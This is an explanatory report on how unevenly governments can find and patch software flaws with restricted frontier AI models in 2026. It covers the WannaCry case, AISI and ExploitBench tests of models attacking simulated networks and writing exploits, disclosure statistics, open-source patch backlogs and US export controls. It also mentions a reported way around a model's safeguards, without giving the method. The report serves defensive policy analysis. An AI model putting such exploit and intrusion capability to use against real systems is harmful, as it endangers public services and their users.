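# Unequal national capacity to find and patch software flaws with frontier AI

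## How is a software flaw found, fixed and exploited, and what do governments do about it?

Every government depends on software that contains mistakes, which attackers can find and use to steal data or stop public services. Countries have long differed in how well they find and repair such flaws. AI added a new difference in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became able to find serious flaws in bulk and their developers kept the strongest from the general public. In April the US company Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in the Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI followed within days with GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security specialists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*.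 Under this kind of release, called restricted access, only users whom the developer or a government has approved may use the model, or its full cyber abilities.

Some states may therefore get access to these models, or learn about the flaws the models find, well before others. Those states could repair their systems early while poorly resourced states stay open to attack. Whether this happens depends on a repair process much older than AI, in which different people find a flaw, write the fix and install it.

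### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software's owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a flaw. Building an exploit takes time and skill, even for someone who knows of the flaw, but a novice can often run one that somebody else has built. A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects only the systems where someone has installed it.

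CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, describes who does what from a flaw's discovery to its repair. The work has five steps: discovery, validation, writing the patch, publication and installation.

Almost anyone can find a flaw: the software maker's own engineers, an outside researcher, a security company, an intelligence agency or a criminal. Someone who wants it fixed reports it to the maker (the vendor), or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer. An attacker who finds it first keeps it secret and has a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Journalists and companies often use the word for any flaw the vendor does not yet know about, which makes counts of zero-days sound more alarming than they are. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the effects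 of Project Glasswing, cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, even after someone had detected the attack.

The vendor then validates the report. Some reports lack the detail an engineer needs to reproduce the problem, and others describe something the vendor already knows. Valid reports then join a queue. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists what its engineers consider when they rank reports: the time a fix will take across all affected products and versions, the threat to customers and the likelihood of an attack. Until the flaw is fixed, somebody else may find it independently, or news of it may leak. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the more parties know about the flaw and the longer they keep it secret.

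The vendor normally writes the patch, since for most commercial products nobody else can change the code. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the maintainers write it, and some of them are volunteers. Many products contain components from other suppliers, so one flaw can require several organisations to prepare fixes at the same time. Software that a vendor has stopped supporting usually gets no patch, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in it can keep exploiting it for as long as the software stays in use.

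The finder of a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor first and publishing details only after an agreed time, often 90 days. The flaw then receives a CVE, the standard public identifier. Many vendors publish on a fixed schedule, which is monthly for Microsoft and quarterly for Oracle.

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch. The advisory describes the problem, and the patch changes a particular part of the program, so a skilled reader can compare the old and new versions to find roughly where the mistake was. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning one that is already public or patched but can still be exploited wherever the patch is not installed. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the US government's standard guidance on the subject, note that risk usually rises at this point because attackers become more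 likely to develop exploits. Mosk cites an older finding that attacks on a flaw can grow by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Withholding the patch would be worse, because it would leave every user exposed to anyone who already knew about the flaw.

Most published flaws have no known attacks. Mosk counts 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, more than 5,000 a month, and finds public evidence of attack within three months for only about 1 per cent of flaws. An organisation with few staff therefore has to judge which handful of each month's patches are urgent, and it can choose the wrong ones.

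Whoever runs the software has to install the patch, which is often not simple. Souppaya and Scarfone list common reasons for delay: the organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, update other programs that interact with the software, or train its employees. Managers may also resist, because a patch that goes wrong can stop work across the whole office. Security teams would ideally install the most critical patches within hours, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that some organisations take months.

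The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and a given system is still unpatched. It can vary widely between systems that run the same program. Two ministries may receive a patch on the same morning, and one may install it that night while the other waits until the following year. This variation is hard to study because public records show when a vendor published a fix, but not whether or when users installed it. Mosk acknowledges this limitation in his own data.

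### Four roles for a government

A government is first of all a user of software. Its ministries, hospitals and tax offices install patches, or fail to, like any company.

Many countries have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that warns and helps public bodies and critical services. The team can pass on a vendor's advisory and explain why it is urgent, but it may have no power to make anyone act on the advisory.

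Some governments search for flaws themselves. The best-known example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence by breaking into computers and can use flaws that nobody else knows about. Keith Alexander, who directed the agency from 2005 to 2014, said that it discloses about 90 per cent of the flaws it discovers to the companies that make the software, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report from 2017. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and it does not show how dangerous the remaining flaws are. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, said that disclosing everything would be "unilateral disarmament". Since 2014 the US government has used a process under the National Security Council to weigh whether to disclose flaws.

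Governments also act as attackers. An agency that keeps a flaw to spy with is an attacker from its target's point of view, and some states go beyond spying to extortion or sabotage. A large state may use software, run a warning team, search for flaws and attack others, all at the same time. A state with little money still has to use software and may run a small warning team, but it often has nobody who searches for flaws.

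### The Windows flaw behind WannaCry

All four roles appear in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It spread between computers through a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files within an organisation.

- Before 2017: the NSA used an exploit for this flaw, named EternalBlue, for more than five years. Former employees told the Washington Post, anonymously, that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it to Microsoft.
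- August 2016 to early 2017: a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first set of exploits in August and a list of further tools in January. The NSA learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue and warned Microsoft.
- 14 March 2017: Microsoft released the patch, under the label MS17-010. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that the company, which normally thanks the people who report flaws, named nobody for this one.
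- 17 March: NHS Digital, the technology body of England's National Health Service, told hospitals to install it.
- 14 April: the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue itself. Microsoft replied that the March patch already covered it, and the US government issued a public alert, which survives as CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017).
- 28 April: NHS Digital repeated its instruction.
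- 12 May: WannaCry spread around the world. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries; US officials spoke of more than 150 countries. That evening a security researcher triggered a kill-switch in the program, and it stopped locking machines.
- 18 December: the US government publicly blamed North Korea, as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reported.

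The flaw was a zero-day while only the NSA was using it, and became an n-day on 14 March, when the patch was released. Ordinary Windows computers had by then been exposed for years, and their owners could have done nothing about it. The leak on 14 April let many more people exploit the flaw. Users had 59 days to install the patch before the attack, 28 of them after the leak.

The NSA's ability to find flaws did not protect other Windows users while it kept this one secret. Once Microsoft knew about the flaw, it released a patch in time, on the same day for every country with a supported version of Windows. But England's health service did badly at installing the patch. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and similar services. It also found that the attack locked 34 of those trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out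 of devices. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March patch would have protected them.

The hospitals had received two warnings, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had followed them, and NHS Digital could not order a hospital to act. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. About 5 per cent of the service's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft issued a patch only after the attack, and some of that equipment was inside MRI scanners that hospital staff could not update themselves. The auditors noted that properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. Patching moved quickly once there was an emergency, and by the evening of Sunday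 14 May, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches.

People disagreed about who was to blame. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) criticised governments for hoarding flaws and compared the theft to the loss of Tomahawk missiles, but conceded that customers must update their systems. Thomas Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure to Microsoft had worked but the warning had failed, because no senior official told the public how serious this particular patch was.

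The case offers mixed evidence on inequality between countries. Britain is rich, had the patch on the first day and warned its hospitals twice, so neither money nor early notice guarantees that a patch gets installed. Computers in the United States mostly escaped. The Daily Herald report mentions that the US military and many other institutions had updated especially vulnerable software in the years since the NSA began using EternalBlue. This is consistent with a head start for the state that knew of the flaw, but the report does not establish that this knowledge prompted the updates, and the kill-switch also limited the damage. The other victims the report names, Russia's interior ministry and tax offices in Brazil, are also in large countries.

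### Where AI enters

An AI model could help with several of these steps. It can search code for flaws, check whether a reported flaw is real and draft a patch. Attackers can use it to search for the same flaws, or to help turn a published patch into an exploit before users have installed the patch. It is less clear how a model would help a hospital make time to restart its scanners, or give a warning team the authority it lacks.

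Access to AI models also differs. The strongest models have gone first to approved users, but open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, are as available to a small country's defenders as to its attackers. Early evidence from companies suggests that access to the strongest models helps with finding flaws. Mosk estimates that the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms without access. The Glasswing firms make software and have large engineering staffs. A ministry that only runs their products benefits from their discoveries when it installs the patches.

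## How much do the newest models speed up finding and fixing flaws?

The newest models have made finding flaws much faster. Repair has sped up less, and the clearest gains are at companies that can change their own code. The evidence comes from tests of the models' abilities, public records of flaws that companies disclosed after they gained access to the models, and Anthropic's counts of flaws its models found in open-source software.

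### Tests of attack skill

Published tests mostly measure how well models attack software, partly because that is easier to score. Testers can check whether an exploit works, but nobody knows how many flaws a program still contains after a search.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Models must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

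A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

These networks were easy targets because they were small and had no active defenders or defensive software. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems by itself once someone gives it access, but that the test cannot show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

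ExploitBench measures a narrower skill, which is turning a known flaw into an exploit. According to Anthropic, the test uses 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes. Its makers, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, said they chose V8 because it is widely used and has several layers of defence.

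AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran ExploitBench on several models. Mosk quotes its scores, which measure the share of attack goals each model achieved: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable public model. The Decoder had earlier reported results on a scale of 0 to 16, which show a wider gap. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 with occasional human hints and reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but Mythos Preview leads clearly in both.

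Anthropic helped to fund or otherwise support ExploitBench, so it is useful to check its results against other tests. On an academic test of 898 real flaws, which Mosk also cites, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. That lead is smaller than on ExploitBench, and even Mythos Preview failed on more than four in five flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined several tests and also found a large jump in the ability to write exploits. It said some older tests had hidden the gap because both models scored near the maximum.

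ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so a high score is not evidence that the model can find flaws. The test is more relevant to n-days, which are flaws that have already been published, because a model that quickly turns one into an exploit leaves organisations less time to install the patch. Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

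The early figures on finding flaws come from companies using the models, as reported by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. All these test results date from the spring and summer of 2026, so they are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models could do by the end of that year.

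### What changed at the companies with access

Test scores and company anecdotes don't show whether access changes how much insecure software gets repaired. Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, looked for the effect in public records by counting how many of 176,384 CVEs each company had disclosed each month. He compared 13 large US firms that had early access through Project Glasswing (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models.

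He uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at firms without access to Mythos Preview from the change at firms with it. A simple before-and-after count would also include the effects of everything else that happened in 2026, such as better public AI tools.

By his averages, a Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month in the six months before the April 2026 launch and 116 a month in the six months after, about four times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, a rise of 23 per cent. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have risen by 23 per cent anyway, access multiplied them by about 3.2.

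Microsoft and Google dominate that calculation. Mosk's main estimate gives each firm's proportional growth equal weight, using the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect absorbs permanent differences, such as Microsoft selling more software than a router maker. The month effect absorbs whatever happened to everyone in that month. What remains is β, the effect of access, and Mosk estimates it at 0.784. That corresponds to a rise of about 120 per cent, or 36 extra disclosures per firm per month.

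The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent, and flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. AI finds memory errors most easily because they make a program crash, but the increase also included mistakes such as missing permission checks. Finding those requires an understanding of what the software should do. The firms did not seem to be clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

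Repairs kept pace with disclosures, at least for the flaws Mosk could track. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. The Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing these flaws, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. They were already slow before they had access, fixing only 28 per cent of these flaws within 90 days. The groups that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

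Attackers seem to have ignored most of the additional flaws. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, relative to the Chinese firms. But both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That is 1.9 per cent of the roughly 340 flaws the firms disclosed each month before the launch, and would be 1.1 per cent if disclosures rose by two thirds and attacks stayed the same. As Mosk notes, the lower share therefore does not show that early access prevented any attacks. He adds that, before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the zero-days they used in the months after it.

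Outside researchers, who search other companies' software for credit or payment, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. If this holds up, software from companies without access also got more attention. The numbers per person are small, though. Even among researchers who worked mostly on Glasswing code, the drop was about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier decline.

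### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic did not pick the 13 firms at random; they are among the world's largest software makers and have security teams that could use a new tool at once. The Chinese firms are mostly much smaller, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. Mosk's method can account for these differences if the two groups' flaw counts would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but his indirect checks are reassuring. The groups did not clearly diverge in the months before access, and testing a false launch date one year earlier shows no effect. The estimated increase is still 100 per cent or more when any single Glasswing firm is left out, and about 90 per cent when the comparison is limited to 27 well-known Chinese technology firms.

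China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If the authorities had responded to Mythos Preview by holding flaws back, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk finds that disclosures rose instead. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month, up from 46, and the number published through independent bodies also rose. He cannot rule out that some flaws never reached any public database.

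Several launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March, but the main estimate counts March as a month without access for them, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February makes the effect look larger, because the Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63 per cent.

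Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. This is closer to comparing like with like, but he has to stop in May, because some of these firms may have gained access in June. The results differ in several places:

| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Compared with 267 Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
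| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, with weak statistical support |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a full comparison | No clear change |

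The 40 per cent figure may be too low, since some of the 26 probably had access all along. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 further organisations at the launch without naming them, and its May update cites Cloudflare, one of the 26, as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare disclosed no flaws in April or May. Most of the bugs were presumably in Cloudflare's own services, which it can fix without telling anyone, or were still waiting for a fix. Either way, CVE counts leave out many of the bugs found with the model.

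The Glasswing firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds a month per firm to 32, which is the best evidence that access to Mythos Preview mattered. But this accounts for only a third of the increase in flaws found. About two fifths of the increase came from people outside the affected company. Some of them may work for other Glasswing members or for Anthropic, but many had no access to Mythos Preview and may have used public models or simply responded to the publicity.

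Early access very likely raised disclosures by a large amount, but estimates range from around 40 per cent to more than 200 per cent, depending on the comparison. The fall in the share of flaws exploited is much less certain, and Mosk calls this result suggestive. In the main comparison period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication.

### The backlog in open-source software

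The situation is worse for open-source software, where Anthropic has used its models to search more than 1,000 projects. The company publishes running totals on a public dashboard, which gives figures for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The May totals are still available in a message to a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in the company's update from the same week.

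| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day.

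More flaws are still waiting to be reported. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 6,009 of them real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, but the company acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

These totals are uncertain because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those flaws may not be real. Anthropic may also be missing some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in June that almost nothing had been patched and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected mainly that Anthropic withheld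 the details needed to check it.

About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with the list of individual findings that Anthropic publishes beside it, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He counted 202 patched flaws on the list, compared with the 421 given on the dashboard. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but anyone can repeat his count.

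He also found that the model exaggerates severity. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The security firms that Anthropic hired agree with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88 per cent of cases on the November dashboard. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to the danger. Garrity also cites five findings from Mythos Preview in the widely used program curl, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

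So the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than the headline totals suggest. But even if only a tenth of the 37,966 were dangerous, that would be several times the number that maintainers have patched.

### Why checking and repair lag behind

A model can search many projects at once, and each additional search takes little human time. Most of the later work still depends on people, who have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a maintainer can use. Anthropic brought in six security firms for this work and still describes human review as the bottleneck.

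The report then goes to a maintainer, who may be a volunteer. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, so they cannot assume a new one is right. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. According to the May update, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Whoever writes the patch has to remove the flaw without breaking programs that depend on the old behaviour, then release a new version.

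Better models can do part of the repair work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws. But the speed of repair seems to depend more on who controls the code and has paid staff. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for checking one's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers patched 629 over a much longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, which did not require disclosure to volunteers. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it and fixed 271 flaws for a single version.

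Large companies may also be falling behind on fixing flaws, which the CVE record would not show. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. He concludes that limited capacity to fix flaws may already be holding up the undisclosed ones. His finding that repair did not slow covers only flaws that had been fixed and published.

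Delay is risky even when nobody leaks anything. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which means someone else had already found them. An attacker could also find flaws this way, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

### From software companies to state agencies

None of this evidence covers governments. The closest match is an agency that writes its own software, such as a tax office with an online filing system. It controls the code, so it could search for flaws and fix them as the customers of Claude Security did, provided it has engineers or a contractor obliged to do the work. An agency that bought its system and never received the source code would find this much harder.

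Governments get most of their software from outside vendors. When a vendor with early access fixes a flaw, the patch goes to its customers everywhere, as the Windows patch did before WannaCry. Some open-source fixes particularly help poorer states. For example, the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard include a serious one in DHIS2, a health-data platform used by health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries.

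The companies' speed at producing fixes, which Mosk measured, does not make ministries faster at installing them. That work has probably become harder. The 13 Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws rose from about 380 a month to about 1,500. A single update can fix dozens of flaws, so the work does not grow fourfold, but an office that installs only the urgent patches has many more to sort through. The number of Glasswing flaws with published exploit code also rose by about two thirds, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers had not made noticeably more use of them within three months, but an agency that takes a year to patch is exposed for far longer than Mosk could observe.

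An intelligence agency with access to such a model could presumably find flaws at a similar rate to a large vendor, but it might not report them. The NSA, for example, used EternalBlue for years before reporting the flaw it exploited. The Glasswing firms were searching their own products and had every reason to repair them, so Mosk's results cannot show how many flaws would get fixed if governments did the search.

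The attack tests may apply more directly to poorly resourced agencies than to the companies in Mosk's study. AISI's simulated networks had nobody watching them and no software to detect an intruder. Small public offices often operate in much the same way, unlike large banks.

Old software adds a further risk because an attacker can use the patch for a supported version to look for the same mistake in older versions that will never get a fix. Flaws present in many versions of a product were among those that became more common after the launch, rising by nearly 80 per cent at the Glasswing firms relative to the Chinese firms.

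## Which governments get the models and the findings first?

The United States had the strongest models first. Britain could test them from April 2026, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency waited until September and India's national CSIRT until the autumn. The public bodies known to have access serve the United States, Europe, NATO and India. Anthropic has not published the full list of organisations with access, so other governments may also have it.

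A government can also learn of flaws without running a model, through a vendor, a domestic law or its own spies. This advantage predates AI and is harder for outsiders to observe.

### The first recipients

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with its US launch partners and more than 40 other unnamed organisations. Most of the early users were American, and they included government agencies and several banks, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The UK's AISI could also test the model, Mythos Preview. British officials learned from this access how dangerous the model was, but AISI does not repair government computers, so the access did not directly fix any flaws.

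Other governments were worried and wanted access. In April, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting about the risk to the country's banks. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies should be included because they maintain code used worldwide, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Europe, finance ministers and the European Commission pressed for access. In late May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to have it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

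On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* described this as an expansion beyond the US and UK. The new members worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and many maintained software that other organisations and governments rely on.

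Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a small country's ministry would rarely affect that many, but an attack on the ministry's software supplier might. The 15 countries are those where the partners are based, so a power company can have the model while its country's national CSIRT does not.

Some reports said the new members included NATO, ENISA and bodies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The European Commission has confirmed that ENISA got access, though months later. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* lists NATO as a member without saying when it joined or which part of NATO uses the model. The Five Eyes claim is harder to check because Anthropic declined to name the additional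 participants, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. American and British access is well documented, but Canadian, Australian and New Zealand access is unconfirmed.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

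On 12 June, the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older public models stayed available.

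The letter followed a report that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could do what the report described. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

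Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, gives several reasons for doubt:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's trained parameters, or weights.
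- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

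An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick that the directive raised important questions for the whole US AI industry. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

The government loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, while Reddie (2026), in Tech Policy Press, described them as major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's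 Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 did not change.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other domestic and foreign partners. Foreign members of Glasswing therefore no longer faced a licence requirement, but they still had to wait for access to Mythos 5.

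As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give US officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, tell them about serious ways around its safeguards and send them its reports on attackers before publication. Spencer Fane, another US law firm, points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

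Axios wrote that losing access had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but the details that have come out are more mixed. Techzine reported that the directive did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model, and that at least some early partners kept using it. ENISA had an invitation but no access yet, and the controls complicated its negotiations. How much repair work allied organisations lost is unknown. They learned that the US government could cut them off without notice, and that officials in Washington would restore American users' access first.

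### What foreign governments have had since July

The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AISI did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If that is right, even Britain, a close US ally that had tested the first version in April, was a version behind by September.

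ENISA was in a better position with OpenAI because it already had the company's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI gives models without the usual cyber restrictions only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. It limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. It is therefore unclear which of these abilities ENISA could use. AISI tested Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards switched off, so British officials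 still had one of the strongest models to study.

India's national CSIRT, CERT-In, had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by early November, according to *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* in The Indian Express. The table shows when access became publicly known, which may be after it began.

| Public body | Known access | Time after the April launch |
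|---|---|---|
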